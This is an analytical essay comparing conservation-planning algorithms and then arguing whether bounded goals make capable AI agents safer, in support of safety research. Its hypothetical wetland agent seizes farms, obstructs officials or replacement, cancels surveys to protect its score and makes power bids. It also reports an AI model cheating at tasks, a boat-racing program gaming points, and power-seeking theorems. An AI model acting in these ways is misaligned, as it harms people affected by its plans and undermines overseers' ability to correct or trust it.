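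Carwardine and colleagues agree that the smoother curves are more realistic, but point out that their shapes are hard to determine. A curve that never stops rising also gives planners no clear goal, and many need to know when they have met their short-term aims. Possingham, one of Marxan's two creators, was a co-author, so people on both sides of this debate have an interest in a particular program.

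Their positions are closer than the rival programs suggest. Cavalcante and colleagues recommend the minimum-set approach when a law requires a documented minimum, and maximization when land becomes available gradually or when nobody knows enough to set good targets. Laitila and Moilanen proposed a method that combines the two.

### Training a planner

Marxan and Zonation calculate one plan from fixed data, but governments usually create reserves over many years, while the climate and the condition of habitats change. In 2022, Daniele Silvestro and colleagues introduced CAPTAIN, which plans in steps using *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions in a simulation, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward.

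A program trained to maximize a reward can earn nearly the best possible reward without following the best policy. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, trained one to set fishing quotas in a simulated fishery whose ideal policy they already knew. Over 100 simulations, its total reward was indistinguishable from the ideal policy's, but it left slightly more fish in the water. It departed furthest from the ideal when fish were very abundant, which had rarely happened in the simulations. The mistake was harmless here, but the researchers could not have found it from the reward alone.

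The original CAPTAIN study, published in 2022, compared the program with Marxan. *Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as showing that a trained planner can "substantially outperform Marxan". Silvestro worked on both papers and is affiliated with CAPTAIN, so independent tests would be valuable. In a later review of the field, Giakoumi and colleagues still considered AI's ability to solve a range of conservation problems untested.

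Quintero Ossa and colleagues applied the CAPTAIN program to 583 marine species around New Zealand. It had to choose 17,000 squares of sea to protect. The original version chose 1,000 squares at a time and was judged during training only on the result of a whole simulation. The researchers built a version that chose 50 at a time and received a reward after each choice. They then added a component that learned the range of possible results instead of only the average. In a final version, they trained the program only on the worst quarter of its simulations, hoping to make it more cautious.

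The table shows how many species were in each Red List category at the end of the simulation. The last column shows the result of applying the Red List Index formula to these counts.

| Plan | Least concern | Near threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically endangered | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 395 | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 | 0.855 |
| Original training, 1,000 squares at a time | 532 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 5 | 0.968 |
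| Original training, 50 at a time | 545 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.980 |
| New training, 50 at a time | 530 | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0.973 |
| New training with range of results | 540 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.977 |
| The same, trained on the worst quarter | 548 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0.979 |

All five trained planners did far better than no protection. But the table has no row for 17,000 squares chosen at random or by Marxan, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from good planning rather than from protecting so much sea.

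The difference between the planners came more from the smaller steps than from the new training method. When Quintero Ossa and colleagues retrained the original version to choose 50 squares at a time, it also left no species endangered and had the highest index of all. The new method's main advantage was that it trained in about 19 hours instead of 58.

The remaining differences are too small to rank the planners reliably, because each row comes from a single training run. Quintero Ossa and colleagues tested every planner against ten patterns of random disturbance, such as marine heatwaves, but the disturbances were too mild to change the counts. They write that training on the worst quarter improved no measure, but their counts show fewer near threatened and vulnerable species than in the row above, and two more endangered ones. This version also had twice as many simulations per training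 update, so the comparison was not quite fair.

Above all, these results are simulated. The program predicts each species' category from maps of suitable habitat and a single climate scenario. The 340 steps in a simulation don't correspond to any number of years, so the counts aren't forecasts of what New Zealand would achieve by a particular date.

### Limits inside and outside the reward

In the New Zealand study, the limit of 17,000 squares is a hard constraint, separate from the reward. The program earns reward by picking squares with more ecological value than the average of those still available. Without the limit, it could keep earning reward by adding squares as long as it found above-average ones.

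In other versions of CAPTAIN the cost of a plan counts in the reward itself. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, train the program to choose land for restoration with this formula:

total reward = w₁ × carbon + w₂ × biodiversity + w₃ × budget

The budget term falls as the plan becomes more expensive, and the weights determine how much each term matters. The plan still restores a fixed number of squares, but it can include expensive ones if the carbon or biodiversity gains are large enough. In the simulations, giving biodiversity even a low or moderate weight greatly improved the results for threatened species, while the plans stored only slightly less carbon.

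No plan can exceed the limit in the New Zealand study, however large the benefits. The budget term only penalizes spending, so a plan with large enough benefits could still overspend. But a hard limit restricts only the quantity being counted, which here is the number of squares. Any two plans with 17,000 squares are equal under it, even if one of them would close a village's only fishing ground.

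The biodiversity term in the restoration study can also rise when a species declines, because it measures the share of each species' surviving individuals that are in restored squares. If 30 of a species' 100 plants are in restored squares, the share is 30 per cent. If 40 of the plants elsewhere die, the share rises to 50 per cent.

This is probably harmless in CAPTAIN, because the program can only choose squares to restore and can't clear the forest where the other plants grow. If a program with the same biodiversity term were also allowed to approve logging, it could sometimes raise that term by letting unrestored forest disappear.

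### What the planners still optimize

Minimum-set planning sets a target for how much of each species to protect and minimizes the cost of meeting it. With Zonation, people instead fix the area, and the program maximizes coverage within it. In the comparisons between the two, each method therefore limited one quantity and optimized another, so the results can't show how a bounded goal compares with maximizing an ecological index without limit.

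Planners need to choose the quantity they optimize as carefully as the target. For one of their measures of cost, Delavenne and colleagues used the profitability of fishing in each part of the Channel, based only on data from French authorities and ports. French boats dominate the area, with 641 longer than 10 metres in 2005, compared with 49 English ones. With this measure, both programs placed most of the priority areas on the English side.

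The programs met their targets at a low cost to the French fleet, but their measure of cost left out the English fleet's losses. This is similar to leaving farmers out of an ecological index. Raising or lowering the target would not have corrected the measure of cost.

No one lost a fishing ground because of the map by Delavenne and colleagues, who recognized that concentrating reserves in English waters would hurt local communities more and judged such a plan politically untenable. Quintero Ossa and colleagues intend CAPTAIN to advise people, who would have to take its recommendations through legal and political processes before protecting anything. Marxan, prioritizr, Zonation and CAPTAIN only produce plans, which people can reject before any reserve is created or any farmer evicted.

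## Whether a bounded goal makes a capable system safer

The choice of goal matters more for a system that carries out its own plans than for one that only draws maps. Suppose an agency gives an AI system a budget and the authority to sign contracts, and asks it to restore 300 hectares of wetland by the end of 2030. Most people would probably feel safer giving that instruction than telling the system to restore as much wetland as possible. The argument behind this feeling has four steps:

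1. A system that optimizes a proxy hard enough will push it past the range in which it tracks what people want.
2. A system that can finish its task gains nothing by pushing further.
3. A system that pushes less will take fewer resources from other people, and will have less reason to resist when they correct it or switch it off.
4. A threshold is therefore safer than an index to maximize.

### Pushing a proxy too far

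There is good evidence that optimizing a proxy too hard can stop it from tracking the real goal. OpenAI's boat-racing program, for example, collected points while its boat burned. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a much worse case. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

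The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this story assumes a system with a very primitive grasp of instructions. He gave the same task to GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Such a model would presumably also know that an agency asking for wetland doesn't want a village flooded.

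Thorstad is right that modern models understand far more than the boat-racing program did. But what a model says in conversation is weak evidence of how it behaves when given a task. OpenAI's o3, for example, cheated at its tasks even though it told METR that users would not want this. Better understanding makes such failures less likely but doesn't rule them out, so a limit on how far a system pursues its goal would still be useful.

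### A task that never ends

But a threshold may not provide such a limit. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. The AI might not stop after making a million, because it could have miscounted or "merely hallucinated making the million paperclips". It can always raise its chance of success a little by checking again and building better equipment to check with. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to the book, makes the same point with a goal of only ten paperclips.

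The wetland system could face the same temptation. Suppose it has three plans:

| Plan | What the system does | Chance of restoring 300 hectares | Farms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | restores land that owners volunteer | 0.95 | 0 |
| Buffer | also buys out the farms next to the wetland | 0.99 | 20 |
| Catchment | takes over every farm upstream and controls the river | 0.9999 | 2,000 |

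A system that maximizes its chance of success chooses the catchment plan. Closing the last 1,980 farms raises that chance by less than one percentage point, but the objective includes no penalty for closing them. If a fourth plan had a 0.99999 chance of success, the system would choose that instead. No plan reaches 1, so there is always room to increase the chance of success.

The best reply is that these gains shrink quickly, so even a small concern for something else will outweigh them. Suppose the agency subtracts a penalty from the system's score for every farm a plan closes. The catchment plan adds 0.0099 to the chance of success and closes 1,980 more farms than the buffer plan, so a penalty of just over 0.000005 per farm is enough to rule it out. A penalty above 0.002 would also rule out the buffer plan, leaving the agreement as the highest-scoring option.

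An open-ended goal would instead give the system one point for every 300 hectares, without limit. A catchment plan that restored 30,000 hectares would earn about 100 points, and the agency would need a penalty of about 0.05 per farm to prevent the plan, 10,000 times the penalty needed under the threshold. An agency that greatly undervalued farms might still protect them under the threshold, but not under the open-ended goal.

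I think this is the strongest reason to prefer a bounded goal, although it differs from the claim that the system will stop. It also doesn't protect people whom the objective leaves out. If closing the river to boats raised the chance of success by one in a billion, and the objective gave no weight to fishing crews, the system would close the river.

Animals show that an intelligent creature can have drives that switch off. Vamplew and colleagues point out that people and other mammals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and that several bodily signals keep an animal's salt intake in balance. An animal that has drunk enough turns to something else. But a squirrel with a full stomach still buries nuts in case it is hungry later, which is a mild form of Bostrom's problem. Its other needs limit how long it spends burying them, much as the penalty limits how many farms the wetland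 system closes.

### Any plan that is good enough

Designers could instead tell the system to accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. This approach, called satisficing, removes the reward for raising the chance further. But all three plans in the table meet the threshold, and the rule doesn't favour the agreement over the other two. If the system takes whichever adequate plan is easiest to carry out, it might choose the catchment plan because sending one order to a river authority is simpler than negotiating with 40 landowners.

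In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that even a system with a bounded goal has reason to become a maximiser. His satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set level. If the level is nine paperclips, a 90 per cent chance of having made ten is enough, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Suppose a satisficer, a system that aims only to reach a set level on some measure, has a complicated strategy that would reach that level. It could instead rewrite itself as a maximizer and leave the work to the new version. A maximizer does at least as well on average as a satisficer with the same measure, so rewriting would also reach the level, and it might be easier for a system that can edit its own code. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless very well-designed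 rules forbid this step.

Readers objected that the argument shows only that a satisficer could rewrite itself, and that a system with an adequate plan has no reason to do so. One reader, BruceyB, then described a case where it does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine. If she refuses the nine, she gets ten.

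Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine meets her target. Her average is therefore (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which falls short. She can reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximizer, because she would then hold out for ten and average (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

A satisficer that chose its whole strategy in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself, since it could decide before the toss to refuse the first prize. But it would then be acting as a maximizer, as Armstrong noted. The example also depends on how high the target is. Nine is the best average anyone can get on this show, so Sally can meet a target of nine only by maximizing. With a target of 8.5, she wouldn't need to rewrite herself. The pressure to become a maximizer is strongest when the target is barely within reach.

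The wording of the target also matters. A gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips yields ten on average, so it passes Armstrong's test, although it will almost certainly yield none. Another reader suggested capping each outcome at nine before taking the average, which makes the gamble nearly worthless. This is an improvement, but the system is then maximizing a bounded score, so it again has an incentive to keep making success more certain. Designers can remove that incentive by having the system accept any adequate plan, but they then need another way to exclude extreme plans.

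A satisficer could also cause harm through its helpers without changing itself. The wetland system might start a second program to acquire suitable land without specifying when it should stop. That program would keep buying farms after the first system finished in 2030.

### Keeping options open

Even a system with a modest task has some reason to avoid being switched off. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot sent to fetch one cup will fail if someone turns it off on the way. Bengio and colleagues cite arguments and case studies suggesting that self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever goal a system starts with.

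Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and prove that in many simple environments most reward functions favour keeping options open. Their proof covers only systems that act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to several other ways of making decisions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). These include satisficing, so the extension directly challenges the argument that a bounded goal makes a capable system safer.

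They illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible arrangements. The maximizer takes the outcome worth 10, while the satisficer picks at random from those worth at least 3.

| Utility of dying | Arrangements | Maximizer's chance of survival | Satisficer's chance of survival |
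|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both players survive two-thirds of the time, averaged over the six arrangements, as would a player who ignored the utilities and picked an outcome at random. This happens because two of the game's three outcomes require survival, and the players need no particular drive to stay alive. The satisficer's tendency to survive is weaker in one respect, since it favours survival in only two arrangements and is evenly split in the other four, whereas the maximizer favours survival in four.

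The general theorem for decisions over outcomes has these conditions:

- The system chooses from a finite set of options.
- The larger group of options contains several copies of the smaller group, so that swapping outcomes turns the smaller group into part of the larger one and leaves the full set of options unchanged.
- The system's choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options.

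If the larger group contains *n* copies of the smaller one, then for any assignment of utilities, at least *n* times as many rearrangements of those utilities make the system favour the larger group as make it favour the smaller one. In Pac-Man, *n* is 2.

Turner and Tadepalli accept that this does not prove people will build dangerous systems. The result is no cause for concern if a system shares human interests, and it does not apply to one that makes the same choice whatever its utilities. They speculate that training methods become easier to redirect towards new goals as they improve, and that the tendency will therefore grow with capability. They illustrate this with the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an early machine-learning program could not leave the first room whatever reward it received.

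Thorstad's main criticism, directed at the earlier paper by Turner and colleagues, is that counting rearrangements reveals little about the systems people will actually build. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two values were swapped. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an agency that asks for wetland isn't choosing the system's values at random.

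Thorstad also shows how a designer could reverse the result. In the model, a switched-off system stays in a single state for ever. Suppose the designer replaces that state with Dreamland, a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the system counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour going there. If real systems would behave this way, the danger is easy to remove. But a sensible system might see that one sheep-counting state is much like another, in which case the number of states was a poor guide to behaviour in the original result too.

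I find this criticism convincing against anyone who treats the theorems as forecasts. Thorstad adds that wanting to keep options open is very different from being willing to disempower humanity, just as most people would like more money but wouldn't rob a bank. But the theorems still weaken the claim that satisficing makes a system safe by itself. If a satisficer leaves people in control, it will be because of its particular values and options.

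### What a system could gain from power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the idea that Thorstad attacks. He considers a system that maximizes expected utility but whose goals nobody knows, and treats it as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of results. If one position offers every result that another does and more, the system will do at least as well in the first, whatever its goals. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict which option such a system is more likely to choose.

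His proof compares systems whose goals are easy to satisfy with systems whose goals are hard to satisfy. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the system has one of two powers. It can either remove one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

| System | Score if it removes the worst outcome | Score if it promotes the best outcome |
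|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please system prefers protection against the one bad outcome, while the other prefers a better chance of the one good outcome. A modest threshold makes a system easy to please, because many different futures contain 300 hectares of healthy wetland. Such a system would therefore focus mostly on guarding against threats, which could include officials who want to change its plans.

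Tarsney concludes that most systems of this kind will have an incentive to seek near-absolute power unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has severe drawbacks. A threshold can make the prospects without it very good. Suppose the wetland system could try to seize control of the regional government. Success would guarantee that it reaches its target, while failure would lead people to shut it down and the wetland would be lost. The agreement plan already offers a 95 per cent chance of reaching the target, so the attempt is worthwhile only if it is more than 95 per cent likely to succeed.

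The system that earns a point for every 300 hectares might gain 30,000 hectares, and so 100 points, from a successful bid for power, while the agreement plan brings 0.95 points on average. That system would gain by trying even if the bid had only a 1 per cent chance of success. A bounded goal therefore makes reckless bids much less attractive. But the system with the threshold would also make the bid if it were 99 per cent likely to succeed, so the protection is weakest for the most capable systems.

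This may matter less where many people, companies and governments hold power, because seeking more of it is risky and often means giving up other things. Tarsney thinks his results may be of little use for predicting how AI systems will behave in such a world. One of Armstrong's readers similarly suggested that a satisficer might prefer small requests because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. These risks and trade-offs also deter maximizers, but a system that needs only 300 hectares has less reason to accept them.

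### The open side of "at least"

Overshooting a floor makes a system more certain to reach it, which is why the planner removed every farm on the island. If the agency also sets a ceiling of 400 hectares, the 30,000-hectare catchment plan is no longer acceptable. A ceiling also answers part of Armstrong's argument. As one of his readers noted, a system that gets no score for results above the ceiling has a good reason not to become a maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot.

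However, a system can also act to make sure a total stays under a ceiling. If beavers began to flood the land next to the restored wetland, a system that had to keep the region's total below 400 hectares might drain the new marsh. It might also obstruct a neighbour who wanted to restore a pond. The agency could avoid this by limiting only what the system itself does, for example to restoring no more than 400 hectares, and not the total wetland in the region.

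The agency could limit cost in the same way. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the example of buying ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. For the wetland, limiting the number of farms closed would address the harm more directly than limiting hectares.

### Deadlines

A deadline makes a system safer in one respect, because once the date has passed the system has nothing more to gain from money, land or staying switched on. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting systems to short planning horizons because this leaves less room for complex and dangerous plans. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal systems would gather resources at other agents' expense when they value the distant future almost as much as the present. A system whose goal concerns only the end of 2030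 doesn't meet that condition.

But nature rarely recovers by a date that suits a treaty. Suppose the agency scores the wetland's condition from 0 to 100 and requires at least 80 at the end of 2030. The system has two methods:

| Method | Condition at the end of 2030 | Condition in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping in water | 85 | 30 |
| Restoring the river's natural floods | 70 | 95 |

The system would choose the pumps, even though the other method would produce a much better wetland ten years later. A human manager whose bonus depended on the 2030 survey might do the same, but would probably worry about how the neighbours would react in 2031.

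Asking for a result as soon as possible is riskier than setting a date. In Russell's cancer story, mass experiments are attractive because they save time. One of Armstrong's readers remarked that people usually want a satisficer to finish quickly, and another replied that it would then be maximizing speed. Under a 2030 deadline, finishing in 2027 scores no higher than finishing in 2029, but it leaves two more years to repair mistakes, so a system that maximizes its chance of meeting the target will still hurry.

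### A duty without an end

Requiring the system to maintain the wetland after 2030 could prevent neglect, but a permanent duty would make the task endless again. It would also make it harder, because a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose the wetland has a 1 per cent chance of being lost each year, independently of other years. The table shows its chance of lasting, and how low the yearly risk must be for that chance to be 95 per cent.

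| Length of duty | Chance of lasting at 1 per cent risk a year | Yearly risk allowed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 74 per cent | 0.17 per cent |
| 100 years | 37 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| 1,000 years | 0.004 per cent | 0.005 per cent |

If a system must protect a marsh indefinitely, any constant yearly risk of losing it above zero is too high, because the loss eventually becomes almost certain. The system could begin with sensible precautions such as wardens and spare pumps. Eventually the largest remaining threats might be people, such as a future minister who wants a road through the marsh or an engineer who plans to replace the system, and the system would always have a reason to stop them.

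The wetland system might also protect its score instead of the wetland. Armstrong considered a satisficer that must never let its expected score fall below the threshold. He pointed out that it could blind itself or turn itself off once it reached the threshold, because without new information its estimate would never change. The wetland system could do the same by cancelling the surveys. To prevent this, the agency would need someone else to carry out the surveys and would have to base the score on their results.

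England requires developers to maintain their habitats for 30 years, a reasonable compromise between measuring a habitat once and requiring it to last forever. An agency could give a capable system a much shorter term, such as five years, and decide at the end of each term whether to renew its contract. If the system's goal covered only the current term, it would have little reason to interfere with that decision. But it would also ignore a threat such as an aquifer that will run dry in 15 years, so people would have to watch for slow problems themselves.

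### Conditions that nobody measures

Bounded goals usually come with conditions, as Target 3 does, and a system can meet the measured ones while the others fail.

One of Armstrong's readers argued that setting many thresholds would make a satisficer safer. People care about hundreds of things, and each extra requirement makes it harder to neglect the ones left off the list. For a wetland, the agency might require breeding birds, native fish and clean water as well as 300 hectares. A shallow concrete pond would meet the area requirement but fail the others. A marsh that met all four would probably have healthy insects too, even though the list doesn't require them.

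Armstrong replied that a list of thresholds is mathematically equivalent to a single threshold, because the system can calculate how far each quantity is above its minimum and require the smallest margin to be positive. He is right, so a system with many thresholds could still pick an extreme plan or become a maximizer. But the reader's point still holds, because the combined requirement is harder to meet in a way that people would hate.

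A requirement without data, such as fair governance, gives no such protection. Hardly any protected areas have had their governance assessed, so a system that treats missing information as success will ignore fairness almost everywhere. Treating it as failure is better because it gives the system a reason to obtain assessments, but also a reason to choose lenient assessors or write the reports itself.

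### Safe but too low

Conservationists worry instead that a threshold low enough to keep a system harmless will leave species unprotected. Governments have already met the Aichi target for land, so a system given that target would have no reason to save more species, though it would also have no reason to take anyone's farm.

A higher target protects more wildlife but weakens the safety argument. Suppose the agency changes the area of wetland it asks for, while the system still relies on landowners to volunteer:

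| Target | Chance of success by agreement |
|---|---|
| 100 hectares | 0.999 |
| 300 hectares | 0.95 |
| 1,000 hectares | 0.40 |

With a target of 100 hectares, the system would try to seize control only if the attempt were more than 99.9 per cent likely to succeed, but with a target of 1,000 hectares it would try at any likelihood above 40 per cent. All three goals are bounded, so safety depends on how easily the system can reach the target by acceptable means. The recovery of every threatened species is also a bounded goal, but it is so hard to achieve that a system pursuing it would behave much like a maximizer.

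Cavalcante and colleagues compared two methods, and the gap in average coverage between them suggests that a low threshold can lead to large losses for wildlife. Extinction is permanent, so raising the target later may not make up for starting too low.

How much of this loss is worth accepting depends on what the system can do. A program that only draws maps cannot seize farms and would gain nothing by avoiding shutdown, so giving it a low target would sacrifice species for almost no extra safety. An agency has a much better reason to keep the target modest when the system can buy land, direct contractors or control a river.

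## Ways to build an agent that stops at enough

A system given only a threshold, such as 300 hectares of wetland, could choose any plan that reaches it, including one that closes 2,000 farms. Researchers have therefore tried to build restraint into how an agent chooses or learns. Several of their designs have a mathematical guarantee, but each guarantee depends on something people must supply, such as a set of ordinary plans or an accurate model of the world.

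### Choosing from the best tenth

A *quantilizer* picks at random from the better plans instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. The institute's announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximizer told to win money on the stock market, which has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer works in three steps:

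1. Designers supply a *base distribution*, a source of ordinary plans, such as those that experienced wetland managers would write.
2. The agent ranks these plans by its objective.
3. It picks at random from the top share *q*, for example the best tenth. Plans that managers would write more often are more likely to be picked.

When the agent discards nine-tenths of the plans, each remaining plan becomes ten times as likely as before. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is disastrous, the agent will therefore pick a disastrous one at most once in 1,000 times, even if all the disastrous plans rank in the best tenth. The general rule is:

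expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from an ordinary plan

This holds for any kind of harm, including harms nobody thought of, so the agency wouldn't have to list farms or fishing crews in the objective. But the protection weakens as the agent becomes more selective.

| Share the agent picks from | Highest chance of a disastrous plan |
|---|---|
| all plans | 1 in 10,000 |
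| best 10 per cent | 1 in 1,000 |
| best 1 per cent | 1 in 100 |
| best 0.01 per cent | no limit |

An agent can draw ten ordinary plans and keep the best, a method Gao, Schulman and Hilton used on chatbot answers. This puts the same limit on the risk of disaster as picking from the best tenth, because a disastrous plan can be chosen only if it is among the ten.

The rule gives little protection against common harms. If one in 50 ordinary plans evicts a community, one in five of the plans in the best tenth could do so. An agent that learned from real conservation plans would also tend to put reserves in remote mountains, as governments do. The risk also grows as the agent makes more decisions. If it made 40 separate decisions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 4 per cent.

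If the target is hard enough that only one ordinary plan in 10,000 would restore enough wetland, the agent has to be so selective that the guarantee disappears. Managers may also write plans that are harmless only because people carry them out slowly and respond to complaints along the way. The base distribution would have to account for what happens when a capable system carries out the same plan.

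### Passing a target range down

Dima and colleagues designed an agent that never maximizes its task measure. Its user specifies a range, called an *aspiration*, for the average total the agent should achieve. Before acting, the agent works out which totals would still be possible after each action. It then gives every later stage its own range, chosen so that these ranges average out to the original one.

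Suppose the agency wants an average of 290 to 310 hectares. The agent can buy a small marsh, after which it could reach between 100 and 260 hectares, or a large estate, after which it could reach between 340 and 600. Neither purchase lets it reach 290 to 310 directly. So the agent shifts the target range down to 240 to 260 for the marsh and up to 340 to 360 for the estate, then tosses a fair coin to decide which to buy. The average over the two outcomes is still 290 to 310.

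Suppose the coin toss selects the marsh. If wet and dry springs are equally likely, the agent might aim for 290 to 310 hectares after a wet spring and 190 to 210 after a dry one, which again averages 240 to 260. It repeats this at each step until the project ends. With several measures, such as hectares, cost and farms closed, the range becomes a shape with several dimensions. To keep that shape achievable, the agent compares it with reference plans, using one more plan than there are measures.

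A satisficer's range always extends up to the best achievable result. The aspiration-based agent can start with the same range, but its ranges tend to shrink as it passes them down. Later ranges may stop short of the best achievable result, so the agent avoids maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would. It also wouldn't need to rewrite itself on Sally's game show. To average nine paperclips, it would aim for ten if it won the toss, and refuse the offer of nine.

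Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet any range that is achievable at the start. But the proof concerns averages, and in the example the agent ends up with far too little land or far too much. They describe a variant that helps, in which each measure records whether a certain event happens, so its average is the event's probability. The agency could then ask for at least a 95 per cent chance of restoring 300 hectares and at most a 0.1 per cent chance of flooding a village.

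Even that doesn't exclude the plan to take over every farm upstream, which has a 99.99 per cent chance of success. The agency might require the chance of success to be between 95 and 97 per cent, but the agent could comply by taking over the farms with a probability of 96 per cent and otherwise doing nothing. To prevent this, the agency would have to make the number of farms closed one of the measures.

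The proof also assumes a finite world in which the agent knows every probability and no situation recurs. A real river catchment has more possible states than anyone could list. Preliminary experiments suggest that an agent with a single measure could learn what it needs by trial and error, but the guarantee would then depend on how well it had learned.

### Capping the reward

A simpler approach is to cap the agent's reward at a level *M* by giving it min(reward, *M*). Results above *M* then earn nothing extra, as with the island planner who counted area only up to 30.

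Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, analysed a similar rule. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and must learn which to play. The paper measures how far each machine's average payout *m* falls short of a threshold *M*, as max(*M* − *m*, 0). If the machines are ways of planting trees and the threshold is 70 per cent survival, a method with 60 per cent survival falls short by 10 points, while methods with 75 and 90 per cent both have zero shortfall.

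Reverdy and colleagues proved that their satisficing problems are equivalent to standard problems with a maximizing objective, so a cap alone doesn't stop an agent from maximizing.

The level of certainty the agent needs makes more difference. A gambler who must find the best machine with certainty has to keep going back to the worse ones, in case early bad luck was misleading. In the long run, the number of returns to a worse machine is at least about:

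(2σ²/Δ²) × ln *T*

Here σ is the typical spread of a single payout, Δ is how much worse the machine is on average, and *T* is the number of plays. With a spread of 10 and a difference of 5, the gambler returns to the worse machine about 55 times in 1,000 plays and 111 times in a million, and the number never stops growing. A gambler who is content to be 95 per cent sure of having found a good enough machine can stop testing after a finite number of plays.

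This partly answers Bostrom's worry about an AI that never stops counting its paperclips. If designers specify a level of confidence below 100 per cent, the agent can reach a point where it has checked enough. But the slot machines in this model never change and can't be tampered with, so the result limits how long an agent checks, not what it does to reach the threshold.

Bounded rewards have also helped in training language models. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), Jiayi Fu and colleagues compared several ways of adjusting the reward and concluded that it should be bounded, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. Their own method gives a reward between 0 and 1, based on how much better the proxy rates a new answer than a reference answer. With two small models, this method still resisted gaming after two full passes through the training data. Its reward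 never becomes completely flat, so the incentive to keep optimizing weakens but doesn't disappear.

### Constraints during training

Designers can also keep a limit separate from the reward. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the program solves:

maximize E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ *d*

The cost can be anything the designers want to limit, such as the number of farms closed, and *d* is the limit. A common method is to train the program on reward − λ × (cost − *d*), where λ is a penalty rate. λ rises while the cost is above *d* and falls while it is below, so designers don't have to guess in advance how heavily to weigh farms against wetland.

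In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Ted Moskovitz and colleagues used this method to put ceilings on proxies. They trained a small language model on a combination of scores for different aspects of a conversation. For each score, they found the point beyond which a higher value went with worse overall quality, and penalized the model for going past it. The model did better on the overall measure than one trained without the ceilings. To find those points, they needed a measure of overall quality they trusted more than the proxies, and conservation rarely has one.

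A limit on expected harm also permits rare disasters. If *d* is one eviction, a plan with a 1 per cent chance of evicting 100 families stays within the limit. A hard limit like CAPTAIN's is stricter, but it works only when designers control the list of available actions. That is easy when the system only selects squares on a map, and much harder when it can write emails and hire contractors.

### Limits on side effects

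Every limit so far applies to something that designers have named. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to cover unnamed harms with *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals:

adjusted reward = reward − (λ/*N*) × Σᵢ |ability to reach goal *i* after acting − ability after doing nothing|

*N* is the number of other goals, which the designers can generate at random. Say there are three, and the agent's ability to reach them would be 10, 8 and 6 if it did nothing. Closing a river to boats changes these to 10, 2 and 5. The changes are 0, 6 and 1, which average about 2.3. If λ is 2, the penalty is about 4.7 points. Gains count as much as losses, so the penalty also applies when the agent acquires more power than its task needs.

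In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tested the method in SafeLife, a set of puzzles in which a careless agent can destroy patterns of living cells. The method needed only one random goal for the agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects, and it increased training effort only modestly.

The penalty measures what the agent could still do, which may differ from what the villagers could still do. Comparing each action with doing nothing can also discourage useful work. If a dam is about to burst, repairing it changes a lot, so an agent with a high λ might not repair it.

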